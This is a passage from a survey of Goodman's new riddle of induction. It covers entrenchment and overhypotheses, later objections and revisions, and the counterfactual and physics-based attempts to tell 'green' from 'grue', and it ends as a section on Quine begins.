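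It is harder to explain why "radioactive" should be preferred to rivals that are just as new. The same samples support the hypothesis that the compound is "radioactive if examined before *t*, and otherwise not radioactive". If neither predicate has been projected before, their histories give no reason to prefer either hypothesis. Goodman offers two solutions. "Radioactive" may be coextensive with a longer phrase that people have already projected, and so share that phrase's entrenchment. A predicate can also inherit entrenchment from a more general one.

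Some predicates are true of whole classes of things. "Bagful of marbles" is one, and so is "uniform in colour" when it describes a collection. Goodman called such a predicate a *parent* of any predicate whose extension is one of those classes. The marbles in bag B make up a bagful, so "bagful of marbles" is a parent of "marble in bag B". The green things, taken together, are uniform in colour, so "uniform in colour" is a parent of "green", but it is not a parent of "grue" if some grue things are green and others are blue.

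Suppose that a few marbles drawn from bag B are red. Suppose also that a list, G, contains marbles scattered over many bags, and that all those examined so far are white. One marble still in bag B is on the list. "All marbles in bag B are red" and "all marbles on list G are white" imply different colours for that marble. "Red" and "white" are about equally well entrenched, and nobody has made a prediction about bag B or list G before. But people have often made predictions about bagfuls and hardly ever about haphazard lists of marbles. "Marble in bag B" therefore inherits more entrenchment than "marble on list G", and the prediction that the marble is red takes precedence.

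Inheritance from a parent predicate counts only where the competing predicates' own records of past projection are roughly equal, so a parent with a strong record cannot put "grue" ahead of "green". Inventing a parent does not help either. One can easily define a predicate that is true of the class of grue things and false of the class of green things, but nobody has projected that predicate, so "grue" inherits nothing from it. The same goes for the rival of "radioactive". The method cannot settle every case, because two new predicates may have parents with equally weak records, which leaves their hypotheses tied.

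### Bags of marbles and degrees of projectibility

So far the theory only sorts hypotheses into three groups. Projectible hypotheses also differ in how far a few instances support them, and Goodman explained this with another example about marbles. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that each held marbles of a single colour, although the colour varied from bag to bag. They then take two marbles from another bag, B, and both are red. From only two marbles, most people would now be fairly confident that all the marbles in bag B are red.

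The emptied bags explain the confidence, even though their marbles did not come from bag B and so are not instances of "all the marbles in bag B are red". The bags are evidence for a more general hypothesis, "every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour". Goodman called this a *positive overhypothesis* of the one about bag B, meaning that each of its two predicates is a parent of the corresponding predicate in the other. "Bagful in the stack" is a parent of "marble in bag B", and "uniform in colour" is a parent of "red". The overhypothesis does not favour red over any other colour, but it makes one or two marbles a good guide to the rest of their bag, and the marbles drawn from bag B are red.

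If every emptied bag had instead held a mixture of colours, the evidence would support "every bagful in the stack is mixed in colour". Goodman called this a *negative overhypothesis*. It lowers the projectibility of "all the marbles in bag B are red", so the same draws would support that hypothesis less.

An overhypothesis has this effect only if it is projectible itself, which means that it has to pass the same tests. How much difference it makes depends on three things:

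- **Its own projectibility.** An overhypothesis in well entrenched terms has more influence, and it may in turn gain or lose projectibility through overhypotheses of its own.
- **The evidence for it.** Two hundred emptied bags are better support than two.
- **How specific it is.** A hypothesis about the bags in this stack has more influence on bag B than one about bags of marbles everywhere.

Goodman gave no formula for combining these factors. He described how hypotheses compare and did not offer a replacement for Carnap's numerical degrees of confirmation.

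The order of the steps matters because an overhypothesis cannot make a hypothesis projectible once a better entrenched one has overridden it. Facts about other gems therefore could not make "all emeralds are grue" projectible while the green hypothesis overrides it. But overhypotheses can help to choose between hypotheses that are tied.

Overhypotheses also let Goodman use the background knowledge that Hempel's definition did not use. Samples of other materials support "every material is uniform in conductivity", which is a positive overhypothesis of "all copper conducts electricity". What people know about men who happen to share a room supports a negative overhypothesis of the hypothesis about third sons. Psychologists later tested whether children learn and use overhypotheses of this kind.

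### Why entrenched predicates are the right ones

An obvious objection is that the theory relies on luck. The history of a language includes many accidents, so it would be remarkable if the predicates people happened to use were also the right ones for induction.

Goodman thought that this complaint confused two questions. The first is why the entrenched predicates are the right ones to project. He answered that their entrenchment makes them right, so there is no coincidence to explain. He held this view for decades. Goodman (1984) wrote that a category is right because people have adopted it in inductive practice, and that rightness "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment". The second question is why some categories and not others became entrenched. Philosophers argue about this, but for Goodman's purpose the answer "does not matter".

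Goodman's reply to the question of why predictions made with entrenched predicates will come true was that nobody knows they will. Emeralds first examined after *t* may turn out to be blue. In that case, the prediction that they would be green will have been false but still valid when people made it, and the prediction that they would be grue will have been invalid even though it came true.

In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), Goodman wrote that people may blame bad luck when properly made predictions fail, but may have to change their practice if the failures are conspicuous or frequent. He acknowledged that choosing "green" over "grue" can look like a rain dance, a ritual whose successes people celebrate and whose failures they explain away. He thought it looks this way only to someone who still wants proof that the practice leads to true conclusions, or at least makes them more likely. He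 suggested that justifying the tests people use to choose between hypotheses may mainly mean showing "not that they are reliable but that they are authoritative".

Goodman did not equate the hypothesis that is most acceptable now with the true one. As Goodman (1984) put it, acceptability is transient, while people take truth to be constant, so even the most acceptable hypothesis of the moment may later have to be rejected.

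Dorst separates the task of identifying the acceptable inductions from the task of explaining why they are acceptable, and observes that readers usually expect the explanation too. Goodman did not recognize this as a further task, because he believed that rules and inferences need no justification beyond their agreement with each other. But he did want the description of valid inductions to be informative. Saying that they are those that use projectible predicates doesn't help someone who can recognize a projectible predicate only by checking whether inductions with it are valid. Goodman thought the record of past projections avoids this problem, because one can consult it without first knowing which inductions are valid.

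Goodman's rejection of Carnap's approach looks puzzling if the aim is only to mark off the acceptable inductions, because English speakers could agree to avoid any predicate whose English definition mentions a date, whatever result the same test would give in a language that starts from "grue" and "bleen". Dorst argues that Goodman's real objection was that such a test implicitly relies on entrenchment. The test excludes "grue" only if one starts from "green" and "blue", and the reason for starting there is that people have been using those words. Goodman thought that if the test depends on custom, one may as well appeal to custom directly.

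Goodman compared his position with Hume's and Kant's. Like Hume, he relied on past regularities, but he included regularities in how people have used words as well as in what they have observed. Like Kant, he held that valid induction depends on how people organize their experience. But he attributed this organization to language, not to anything fixed in the human mind, so he had to allow that it could have been different. If people had spent centuries successfully projecting "grue" and "bleen" and never "green" and "blue", the same rule would make it valid to predict from the same emeralds that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue.

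## Objections to entrenchment and Goodman's revisions, 1965 to 1983

Before Goodman arrived at his rule of overriding, he used separate rules for eliminating hypotheses in the first edition of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. One eliminated any hypothesis that conflicted with the projection of a much better entrenched predicate. This rule eliminated "all emeralds are grue", but not "all emeralds are grund", which is compatible with "all emeralds are green". A second rule was meant to eliminate odd hypotheses that the first did not eliminate for this reason.

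### Kahane's counterexamples and the revision of 1970

In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), Howard Kahane offered counterexamples both to the theory as a whole and to particular parts of it.

The entrenchment theory could favour an old category over a new one that seems better supported. For centuries people counted whales as fish. Suppose a naturalist notices that whales have lungs and suckle their young, and groups them with cows and dogs under a new word, "mammal". Nobody has yet taken a whale's temperature, but every other mammal tested is warm-blooded and every other fish tested is cold-blooded. "All mammals are warm-blooded" and "all fish are cold-blooded" then give conflicting predictions about whales. Because "fish" has the longer record, the theory favours the prediction that whales are cold-blooded, although the anatomy seems to be better evidence than the record.

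Goodman could answer that entrenchment belongs to classes, so "mammal" shares whatever record "animal that suckles its young" already has. The hypothesis about mammals might then tie with the one about fish instead of losing to it. A single measurement of a whale would also violate the hypothesis about fish. But until someone makes that measurement, the new classification gets little credit under Goodman's theory, however good the reasons for it.

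Ackermann (1967), in *Conflict and Decision*, reports two of Kahane's complaints about the particular rules. Kahane held that nobody could clarify the notion of conflict in the first rule, and that both proposed revisions of the second rule were too strong.

Conflict is hard to define. Hooker found that the green and grue hypotheses conflict only if some emeralds are not examined before *t*. So a definition of conflict has to allow some facts to be added, and it matters which ones. Suppose an unopened box contains a ruby, and somebody predicts that everything in the box is green. If conflict depends on all the facts, this prediction conflicts with "all rubies are red", but nobody can know that it does. If conflict depends only on known facts, there is none until someone learns what is in the box.

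If the second rule is strict enough to eliminate "all emeralds are grund" on sight, it will eliminate that hypothesis even when every emerald examined so far is round and it is harmless.

In 1970 Robert Schwartz, Israel Scheffler and Goodman replaced the separate rules with the single test of overriding, in "An Improvement in the Theory of Projectibility". In this version one hypothesis overrides another only if the two conflict, so no rule has to exclude a hypothesis for its vocabulary alone. They also added the class of nonprojectible hypotheses, so the grund hypothesis could be left undecided until someone reports the shapes of the emeralds. However, the revision relied more on the notion of conflict without making it any clearer.

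### Davidson's well-matched predicates

In 1966, Donald Davidson published a different sort of counterexample, which combined two odd predicates into a hypothesis that looks acceptable. In a version with rubies, a thing is "gred" if it is examined before *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and red. "All emerubies are gred" then says that emeralds examined before *t* are green and that rubies not examined before *t* are red. Anyone who believes that all emeralds are green and all rubies are red has to believe this too.

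Neither "emeruby" nor "gred" has any history of projection, and each causes trouble when paired with an ordinary predicate. Davidson concluded that we cannot judge predicates one at a time. Whether a hypothesis is lawlike depends on whether its two predicates suit each other, and "gred" suits "emeruby" as "green" suits "emerald".

Goodman denied, with good reason, that such hypotheses are lawlike. The only emerubies anyone can have examined before *t* are emeralds, and finding that they are green does not make it more credible that the rubies not examined by then are red. The hypothesis is credible because two ordinary hypotheses entail it, and one of these is supported by rubies examined before *t*, which are not emerubies. Davidson wrote in 1970 that he could not see that Goodman had met his point.

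The 1970 rule gives results that neither of them would have found entirely comfortable. If people have seen green emeralds and no rubies, "all emerubies are green" and "all emerubies are gred" have the same support. But "green" is far better entrenched than "gred", so the first hypothesis overrides the second. Once people have also seen red rubies, "all rubies are red" overrides "all emerubies are green", which can then no longer override anything. "All emerubies are gred" does not conflict with "all rubies are red", so it becomes projectible.

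That matches most people's sense of when the hypothesis is acceptable. But Goodman had introduced projectibility as a matter of whether observed instances support unobserved ones, and here they still do not, since a green emerald is no more evidence about rubies than it was before. The rule seems to pick out the hypotheses that are safe to accept, a wider class than those their own instances confirm.

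### Zabludowski's contrived rivals

Under the 1970 rule, a single conflicting and equally well-entrenched rival is enough to block a hypothesis. In 1974 Andrzej Zabludowski argued that a critic can contrive such rivals for hypotheses everybody accepts. If he was right, the theory excludes nearly all hypotheses, whereas Hempel's admitted too many.

Entrenchment may fail to exclude a contrived predicate that has no record of past projections, because a predicate also acquires the record of any other predicate that is true of the same things. Suppose a bowl holds ten marbles, and the nine drawn so far are all red. Nobody would hesitate to predict that the tenth is red. But the tenth marble also satisfies the predicate "is in the shop window or is the tenth marble in the bowl". Several marbles from the window have been examined, and all are blue. This supports the hypothesis that everything satisfying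 the predicate is blue, including the tenth marble.

Ordinarily the hypothesis would fail for lack of entrenchment. But suppose that a certain glassblower made the marbles in the window and the tenth marble in the bowl, and no others, and that people in the town have often made predictions about the glassblower's marbles. The contrived predicate is then coextensive with a familiar one, and at least as well entrenched as "marble in the bowl". The prediction that the tenth marble is red can no longer override its rival, so it is not projectible, even if the people looking at the bowl don't know any of this.

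Goodman and the logician Joseph Ullian answered Zabludowski in a series of papers, including "Projectibility Unscathed" (1976), partly by narrowing the notion of conflict so that two hypotheses do not conflict if one follows from the other. This excludes rivals that a critic makes by strengthening or weakening the hypothesis to be blocked. It does not help with the marbles, where neither hypothesis follows from the other. The best reply to that case may be that the glassblower really is relevant, and that anyone who learned who made the tenth marble would be right to hesitate. But this concedes that a coincidence people have not heard of can make them wrong about whether their own prediction is valid. Goodman had recommended the record of past projections because people could consult it, and they cannot consult a record that depends on unknown coextensions.

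The dispute ran until 1982 and drew in others. *An improvement on Zabludowski's critique of Goodman's theory of projection* (1975) appeared within a year of Zabludowski's critique. Dorst calls Zabludowski's attacks ingenious and the rebuttals equally brilliant. In *A Query on Entrenchment*, Creath also granted that Goodman and his associates had defended the theory ingeniously, but he thought an obstacle to applying it remained.

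### Habit and justification

Most philosophers who reject the theory do so on the grounds that it describes what people do without saying why they should do it, not because of emerubies or glassblowers. Dorst thinks this objection is why Goodman's own solution has received so little attention, although its sympathizers have included Catherine Elgin and Ian Hacking.

Goodman replied that a correct description of the practice is all the justification there can be. The description must then be worth having, and Dorst questions whether it is with a deliberately crude proposal. Suppose someone goes through a dictionary and lists all the projectible predicates. "Is on the list" then separates projectible predicates from the rest without mentioning their history. If separating them is the whole task, the list completes it, and the task looks trivial. Goodman could respond that the list also relies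 on tradition, because it works only if readers take its words in their traditional senses. A reader who took "green" to mean grue would project the wrong predicate. This response is consistent, but it requires there to be a fact about what the traditional senses are.

Another objection applies Goodman's theory to itself. Dorst calls a hypothesis "protoprojectible" at a given time if it is projectible and the time is before *t*, or if it is unprojectible and the time is after *t*. All the evidence that well entrenched hypotheses are projectible is also evidence that they are protoprojectible, but the two claims imply different conclusions about which hypotheses people should accept after *t*. Goodman would choose the first claim because "projectible" is the better entrenched word, but this assumes that entrenchment will remain the right guide, which is the point at issue. Dorst does not consider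 this fatal, and it should not trouble anyone who has given up on proving that induction will work. However, it means that the theory gives people who do not already follow it no reason to start.

A more constructive response is to try to explain why "green" has the longer record. Anyone who had projected "green if examined before 1900, and otherwise blue" from the emeralds known in 1899 would soon have made false predictions. The same is true of every similar predicate whose date has passed, if emeralds have been examined both before and after that date. So perhaps "green" became entrenched because it succeeded where its rivals would have failed. This does show that the record contains more than verbal habit. But the date in "grue" is still to come, and up to now "grue" would have served exactly as well as "green". Concluding that it will fail as the expired predicates did means projecting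 a regularity about such predicates, and one can also describe their history in a way that supports the opposite conclusion.

Goodman did not think such an explanation was needed or likely to be found. He wrote in 1972 that a psychological account of people's original choices would be compatible with his theory, but that without one those choices were "chance choices sanctified by habit". The first person to generalize about the colour of stones had no record to go on. By Goodman's rule, the hypotheses about green and grue were then deadlocked, and the first prediction was not valid, though it began the record that made later ones valid.

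This leads to the complaint that validity should not depend on what a particular community happens to have done. Goodman accepted the dependence but could reply that it has limits. Past use cannot save a hypothesis with a known counterexample, so a community cannot make its favourite predictions immune to evidence. Dorst traces this attitude to the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who influenced Goodman and held that people devise concepts for a purpose and abandon them when they fail.

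The dependence of projectibility on past usage is harder to accept when communities meet. Suppose English speakers encounter an equally large population with an equally long history of projecting "grue". If the records are pooled, "green" and "grue" are now about equally entrenched, and it is no longer valid to predict that the next emerald will be green, although nobody has learned anything new about emeralds. If the records are kept apart, two people looking at the same stones can validly make opposite predictions. A follower of Goodman can accept either result without contradiction, but both are difficult to reconcile with the idea that observed emeralds are evidence about other emeralds.

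### What past speakers meant by "green"

All of these arguments assume that people have been projecting "green" and not "grue". In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a doubt that threatens this assumption and that he found suggested in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. He imagined someone who has never added any number as large as 57. Asked for the sum of 68 and 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past they used "plus" for a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, they should now answer 5 to keep to what they meant before.

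Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. Citing a rule they followed, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result, does not settle which function they meant, because the sceptic can ask what they meant by "count". Their past counting also fits a rule that departs from ordinary counting for heaps made by combining larger heaps than they have combined before. Kripke considered other facts that might settle the question and rejected each.

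Dorst argues that the same doubt undermines entrenchment. The class becomes entrenched rather than the word, so to show that green things have a longer record than grue things, one has to know which class past speakers meant by "green". Everything they applied the word to before *t* was both green and grue. Parents who taught it by pointing at grass and Christmas trees were pointing at grue things, and the words of any description they added would be open to the same question. People's long agreement about what to call green does not show that they mean the same thing by it, because expecting the agreement to continue is projecting a regularity, just as expecting emeralds to stay green is.

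Counting words instead of classes would avoid the difficulty but create worse problems. The word "green" has undoubtedly been projected many times, whatever people meant by it. But that record would support only the prediction that "green" is the right word for the next emerald, without settling what colour the emerald must be for the word to be right. The theory could also no longer explain why projecting "vert" helps entrench "green" and vice versa, or how a new scientific term can be well entrenched from the start.

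Goodman had rejected the answer most people would give, that human beings are built alike and naturally go on from the same examples in the same way. He held that an inborn tendency to pick out green things and not grue things would have to respond to some feature of the green things, and that any such feature would itself distinguish projectible predicates from the others, with no need for a record. He also held that natural selection could not have produced the tendency, because "grue" would have been just as useful as "green" up to now.

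Relying on their own past usage does not help speakers either. Dorst points out that the question then becomes what could make a speaker have one class in mind rather than the other, instead of how anybody knows which class it was. If only their histories of use distinguish "green" from "grue", those histories must belong to two different things, and Goodman's arguments seem to have removed the difference between them.

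Goodman might reply that every inquiry has to take something as clear, and that what people mean by ordinary words is a reasonable place to start. He did not try to refute scepticism about the external world before posing the riddle, and he need not refute scepticism about meaning either. Dorst thinks the cases differ, because the argument that makes it doubtful which classes matter in nature makes it equally doubtful which classes other people have in mind. Goodman therefore cannot raise the first doubt while taking what people mean for granted. Dorst leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or reject the assumptions behind it, and notes that rejecting them would also remove much of the motivation for the riddle.

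It seems better to reject one of the assumptions. People do learn what "green" means from a few examples and go on to apply it in the same way, so something must incline them towards one class over the other. Goodman was too quick to say that this must be a mark on the green things that anyone could recognize, whatever their language or constitution. It could be a fact about human learners. If so, the record of past projections is mainly a sign of what people are disposed to project, and projectible predicates are distinguished from others by that disposition, which Goodman thought he could leave unexplained, rather than by the record.

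## 1960 to 2023: attempts to find a difference between green and grue

"Green" and "grue" could differ in other ways despite Goodman's interchangeable definitions. Several philosophers accepted the definitions and looked for a difference in how people recognize green things, in what the emeralds would have been like if nobody had dug them up, and in the rest of physics.

### Telling by looking

In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein imagined a "Mr. Grue", who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", and asked whether he could tell that something is grue without knowing the date, as an English speaker can with "green". They also argued that one pot of green paint is enough to depict green things of any date, but a painter seems to need both green and blue to depict grue things from before and after *t*. If so, "grue" involves time in a way that "green" does not, whichever word a speaker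 learned first.

Goodman replied the same year that what a patch of paint depicts is a matter of convention. Under Mr. Grue's convention, a grue patch depicts a grue thing of any date, so he too needs only one pot of paint. Mr. Grue also has no practical difficulty until *t*, because he can correctly say "grue" whenever an English speaker says "green". The supposed difference appears only when we imagine the two of them working after *t*.

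Barker and Achinstein had also changed the definition, as *An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle* (1981) points out. On Goodman's own definition, the relevant date is when somebody first examined a thing, not when Mr. Grue looks at it. Their arguments are therefore beside the point as they stand, but they can be repaired. A blog post, *Proving Grue's Temporality* (2008), describes a grue speaker who can study an emerald in perfect light for as long as he likes. He still has to ask when somebody first observed it to know whether it is grue. After *t*, two green stones can match in every physical respect although one is grue, because a miner found it before *t*, and the other is bleen.

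Wesley Salmon gave recognition a more definite role in 1963. He was defending the rule that observed frequencies will continue, which gives contradictory predictions if people apply it to both "green" and "grue". He therefore wanted to start from predicates that a teacher can explain just by pointing to samples that the pupil can see are alike. "Green" can be taught this way. A teacher of "grue" would point to the same grass and emeralds before *t*, so the pupil would presumably learn "green". After *t*, the teacher would have to group old emeralds with newly mined sapphires, and the pupil would not see what they had in common.

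A grue speaker can reply that the old emeralds and new sapphires have in common that they are all grue. Goodman's side can also answer the demand for recognition with an instrument, which Putnam describes in his foreword to the 1983 edition of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. An engineer could build it to flash a light when it scans something green before *t* or something blue after *t*, and anybody could then use it to sort things without knowing the time.

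The instrument needs an internal clock, and a critic may say that it merely checks the date for the user. It also uses the date of the scan, whereas Goodman's definition depends on whether the object was examined before *t*. If someone scans a green emerald before *t* and again afterwards, the light stays off the second time, although the stone is still grue. To match the definition, the instrument would need a record of everything anyone had examined before *t*. A green detector needs neither a record nor a clock. A grue speaker could reply that the green detector is the one that changes, since it responds to grue things before *t* and, among things first examined later, to bleen ones. But only the grue detector contains a clock, and to deny that this is a real difference, the grue speaker would have to redescribe the clock as well.

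So there does seem to be a difference in what people can tell by looking, but it is much less clear why that difference should matter to induction. "Radioactive" is projectible, and nobody can see radioactivity. Having to ask about a thing's past is not always a fault in a predicate either. A doctor cannot tell by looking whether a child has had a measles vaccine, but "vaccinated against measles" supports excellent predictions.

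### What the emeralds would have been like

In "Grue" (1975), the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a difference that bears more directly on induction. He denied that predicates divide into projectible and unprojectible ones, and argued that any predicate can support predictions in the right circumstances. He thought "grue" causes trouble because people overlook the circumstances in which they obtained their sample.

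Arruda (2022), in *Uma alternativa contrafactual ao paradoxo 'grue'*, recounts his examples. Suppose every diamond someone has seen glinted in the light, and all of them were polished. This is no reason to expect an unpolished diamond to glint, because the diamonds seen would not have glinted if nobody had polished them. Or suppose someone draws a red ball from a barrel and examines it. The draw supports the prediction that the other balls are red, but not that they have been examined, since this ball was examined only because someone drew it. But "examined" is projectible if it means that a ball already had somebody's fingerprints on it, because a run of such balls is a good reason to expect fingerprints on the next one.

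Jackson turned this into a condition on inductive inference. Suppose that the observed Fs are all G, and that they all have some further property H. They do not support the conclusion that Fs without H are also G if people know that the observed Fs would not have been G without H. For emeralds, H is "examined before *t*", and the condition works as follows:

1. Take an emerald, *e*, that a miner found before *t*. It is green, and therefore also grue.
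2. Suppose that nobody had examined *e* before *t*. Its colour comes from impurities in the crystal, which would have been there anyway, so *e* would still have been green.
3. A green thing that nobody examines before *t* is not grue, because the definition requires such things to be blue. So *e* would not have been grue.
4. The same goes for every other emerald in the sample. The fact that they are grue therefore does not support the conclusion that the remaining emeralds are grue, while nothing similar prevents the conclusion that they are green.

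Step 3 follows from step 2 and the definition of "grue", so the argument depends on step 2, which is a claim about crystals and mining.

Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, distinguishes versions of the reply by what they require. Jackson required the person making the inference to know statements like those in steps 2 and 3. Samir Okasha and Alfred Schramm require only that the person believe them, and Peter Godfrey-Smith requires only that they be true. On the versions that rely on belief, people who believed that digging up a blue stone turns it green would be justified in expecting the stones still underground to be blue. That seems right, but it does not explain why anyone should accept or reject their belief about digging.

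### Other odd predicates

Jackson's 1975 condition does not block some of Goodman's other examples. One uses emeroses, which are emeralds examined before *t* and roses not examined before *t*. Every emerose examined so far is green and would still have been green if nobody had examined it, so the condition allows the conclusion that the unexamined roses are green. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter added the requirement that the things in the sample would still have been Fs, in this case emeroses, if nobody had examined them. This blocks the inference, because an emerald that nobody examined before *t* would not have been an emerose.

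Godfrey-Smith found a counterexample to the addition. He considered a class containing all emeralds, examined or not, and the roses that nobody examines before *t*. The emeralds in the sample would have belonged to this class and been green even if nobody had examined them. He proposed instead that an inference fails if the things in the sample are G because of some property that not all Fs have. The examined members of the class are green because they are emeralds, and the roses are not emeralds.

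Godfrey-Smith's proposal blocks the bad inference but also many good ones. Black crows are black because their feathers contain melanin, which albino crows lack. Under the proposal, someone who has seen a thousand crows, all black, has no inductive support for "all crows are black", even though they have done nothing wrong. Something usually explains why the things in a sample are alike, and if the generalization is false, the exceptions will usually lack whatever explains it. The proposal therefore comes close to allowing inductive support only for true conclusions.

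Predicates that use names raise a different difficulty. Israel Scheffler's example lists the emeralds in the sample individually, and applies to anything that is on the list and green, or not on the list and blue. If nobody had examined emerald number 5, it would still have been the same emerald, and green, so the predicate would still have been true of it. Goodman's undated marble example of 1946 raises the same problem. If the numbers are painted on the marbles, marble 7 would still have been red with the number 100 on it, and so not "S". But if "marble 100" is just a name, it makes little sense to ask what marble 7 would have been like if it had been marble 100.

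In 2023 Warren offered a version meant to cover all these cases. To apply it, one checks whether the methods of finding and inspecting things affect which things are Fs or which of them are G. It also requires that the method of finding Fs could have reached any F in much the same circumstances. Someone who collects emeralds only in North America therefore cannot conclude that all emeralds are in North America. This requirement is demanding because no present method reaches emeralds on distant planets or those that will form in a million years. Warren's main answer is that conclusions about such things usually rely on scientific explanations as well as samples.

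For predicates that use names, Warren added a requirement about the reasons for a belief. People believe that emerald number 5 satisfies Scheffler's predicate partly because they believe it is on the list. They cannot project "is on the list", because they know that other emeralds are not on it. Warren holds that they also cannot project a predicate if they inferred that it applies to an emerald from the emerald's being on the list.

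Wolfgang Freitag had earlier used a similar idea against "grue" itself. People's evidence that an emerald is grue depends on their evidence that someone examined it before *t*, and they know that no one examined the remaining emeralds before *t*. Dorst objected that this dependence does not distinguish the two predicates independently of language. In *Why Doxastic Dependence Defeats Grue* (2019), Freitag replied that Dorst's argument was inconclusive and that Dorst had confused dependence among beliefs with counterfactual dependence. The dispute depends largely on Barker and Achinstein's question of what Mr. Grue can tell by looking. If he has to combine a stone's colour with its history to know that it is grue, his belief depends on that history, whatever his first language was, but it might not if he could perceive directly that the stone is grue.

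Neth, in *Random Emeralds*, replaces the counterfactual condition with the probabilistic independence of a stone's colour from the time when people observe it.

### Can a grue speaker turn the argument round?

A defender of "grue" can reject step 2 by saying that *e* would have been blue if nobody had examined it before *t*. In that case, *e* would still have been grue but not green. Jackson's condition would then block the inference to "all emeralds are green" but not the one to "all emeralds are grue".

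But having "grue" and "bleen" as basic words gives no reason to say this. Warren points out that people could use these words and still mean the same as English speakers by all their other words. They would express step 2 by saying that *e*, which is grue, would have been bleen if nobody had examined it before *t*. That sounds odd in English, but English speakers believe it too. Both communities agree about what examining an emerald does to it, and the grue inference fails Jackson's test for both. Goodman's exchange of definitions therefore does not remove the counterfactual difference.

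The defender of "grue" has to disagree about more than vocabulary to turn the argument round. The defender might dispute the facts and hold that an emerald's colour depends on whether anyone examines it. Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that Jackson could not claim to know that it doesn't without begging the question. Warren replies that this knowledge comes from a general theory of the physical world, which scientists built by seeking explanations as well as by generalizing from samples. He cites John Moreland's 1976 remark that Goodman's riddle mixes the question of which hypothesis to project with the question of which hypotheses anyone would take seriously as explanations.

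This is a fair answer to someone who accepts the rest of science and doubts only a claim about emeralds, but it is less satisfying as an answer to Goodman. All the measurements behind the general theory were also made before *t*, and they fit a rival theory that treats things examined before *t* differently from everything else. Scientists would reject the rival as a bad explanation, surely rightly, but the counterfactual reply relies on that judgement without explaining it. Roskies claimed only that Jackson's account needed something more, and Warren grants that the background knowledge must itself eventually be explained.

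The grue speaker's other option is to accept the physical facts and disagree about which possible situations are similar. On the usual account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if nobody had examined *e*, it would have been green" is true if *e* is green in the situations most like the actual one in which nobody examined it. Dorst suggested that a grue speaker thinks grue things look alike, and so would consider a situation where the unexamined *e* is blue more like the actual one than a situation where it is green.

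Warren answers that anyone who made such judgements with a clear head would not mean what other people mean by "similar" or "would", so the disagreement would be only verbal. He adds that basing predictions on these altered counterfactuals would be a bad idea. Let *t* be the beginning of 2020, and suppose that someone digs up a previously unseen emerald at *t*. The grue theorist, who has concluded that all emeralds are grue, infers that this one is blue, but then looks at it and sees that it is green.

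The example is convincing about 2020 because that date has passed. Whether it is convincing about a future date depends on what the grue theorist is supposed to accept. Warren assumes that the grue theorist agrees with everyone else about all the physical facts, including the colours of emeralds. If those facts include the colours of emeralds nobody has yet examined, the grue theorist already believes that they are green, and his unusual sense of similarity should not lead him to expect blue ones. If they include only the colours of emeralds examined so far, the claim that he will be disappointed is itself a prediction, and someone who doubts the induction from green emeralds can doubt it too.

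### Rewriting physics

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, considered how much a grue speaker would have to rewrite to remove every difference between grue and green. In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2006), he observes that philosophers had long known that a pattern can continue in many ways. In 1874, W. S. Jevons gave examples of numerical patterns that hold for a while and then break down. According to Norton, Goodman added an argument that no theory of induction can choose among the continuations. Since "green" and "blue" can be exchanged with "grue" and "bleen" in the definitions, any reason to prefer "green" seems to have a counterpart that favours "grue".

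The symmetry argument works only if exchanging "green" and "grue" leaves everything relevant unchanged, and normally it does not. Norton gives the example of gems: those of the same type generally have the same physical properties, including colour, but are not constant in grue-like properties. A theory of induction can use this fact to favour "green". A defender of Goodman can rewrite the fact in grue terms too, but other facts about light and crystals would still break the symmetry, and restoring it completely would require rewriting the whole of science.

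Norton replies that the result would probably not be a rival science. The two versions would contain the same sentences apart from the exchanged words, and no scientific fact would remain outside them to tell them apart. He compares this to motion in special relativity. Two observers moving steadily past each other can write the same laws in their own coordinates, and nothing in the theory shows which of them is really at rest. Someone can still insist that one of them is, but only by supposing a difference that cannot be stated in the theory.

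Norton could not find a simple way to apply the exchange of green and grue to all of physics, so he used an example that works in a similar way. Suppose that at *t* every length and every duration doubles, and every mass halves. The speed of light is a length divided by a time, so its numerical value stays the same. Planck's constant has the dimensions $ML^2/T$, and

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2}{2} = 1$$

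so its value stays the same as well. Green light with a frequency of 550 terahertz would drop to 275 terahertz, which is infrared. Norton calls emeralds "green#" if they reflect the first frequency before *t* and the second afterwards. But clocks would also run at half speed, so an instrument would still read 550. Green emeralds observed before *t* confirm both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green#", and this does no harm, because the two hypotheses predict the same readings. Norton had to leave gravity out of the example, since the gravitational constant would change by a factor of four and reveal the expansion.

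The two hypotheses belong to different total descriptions, and they look contradictory only if one forgets this. Similarly, "this object is of size 1" and "this object is of size 2.54" look contradictory until one learns that the first is in inches and the second in centimetres.

A symmetry can also be complete because there are very few facts to break it. Norton imagines emeralds in the shape of right hands, left hands and spheres. A "reft-handed" emerald is right-handed if examined before *t*, and otherwise left-handed. In an ordinary world, one glove could fit all the right-handed emeralds but not all the reft-handed ones. Norton therefore puts each emerald in a separate space, with no way to carry a glove from one to another and no fact about whether hands in two spaces match. Observers in each space decide which kind of hand to call "right". "All emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds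 are reft-handed" then have the same factual content, which is that no emerald is a sphere.

These examples make it doubtful that a rival to ordinary science could be perfectly symmetrical with it and still disagree with it. In the usual emerald example, however, a single speaker keeps ordinary physics and considers two hypotheses that predict different light from the next stone. Norton accepts that this leaves the older problem of choosing among the continuations of a pattern, and claims only that the symmetry of the definitions does not show that problem to be insoluble. His fact about gems needs support too, because the record of gems examined before *t* does not show which kind of uniformity will last. Norton supports it with further inductions in gemology and chemistry, and holds that particular facts, not a universal rule, justify each inference.

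## 1969 onward: similarity as the basis of projection

Most people's first answer to the riddle is that green emeralds resemble one another and grue ones do not. Quine turned this answer into a theory in "Natural Kinds" (1969). In his view, a predicate is projectible if it is true of all and only the things of some kind. Green things form a kind, unlike grue things, because two green emeralds are more similar than two grue emeralds would be if only one of them were green.

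### Quine on ravens, emeralds and natural selection

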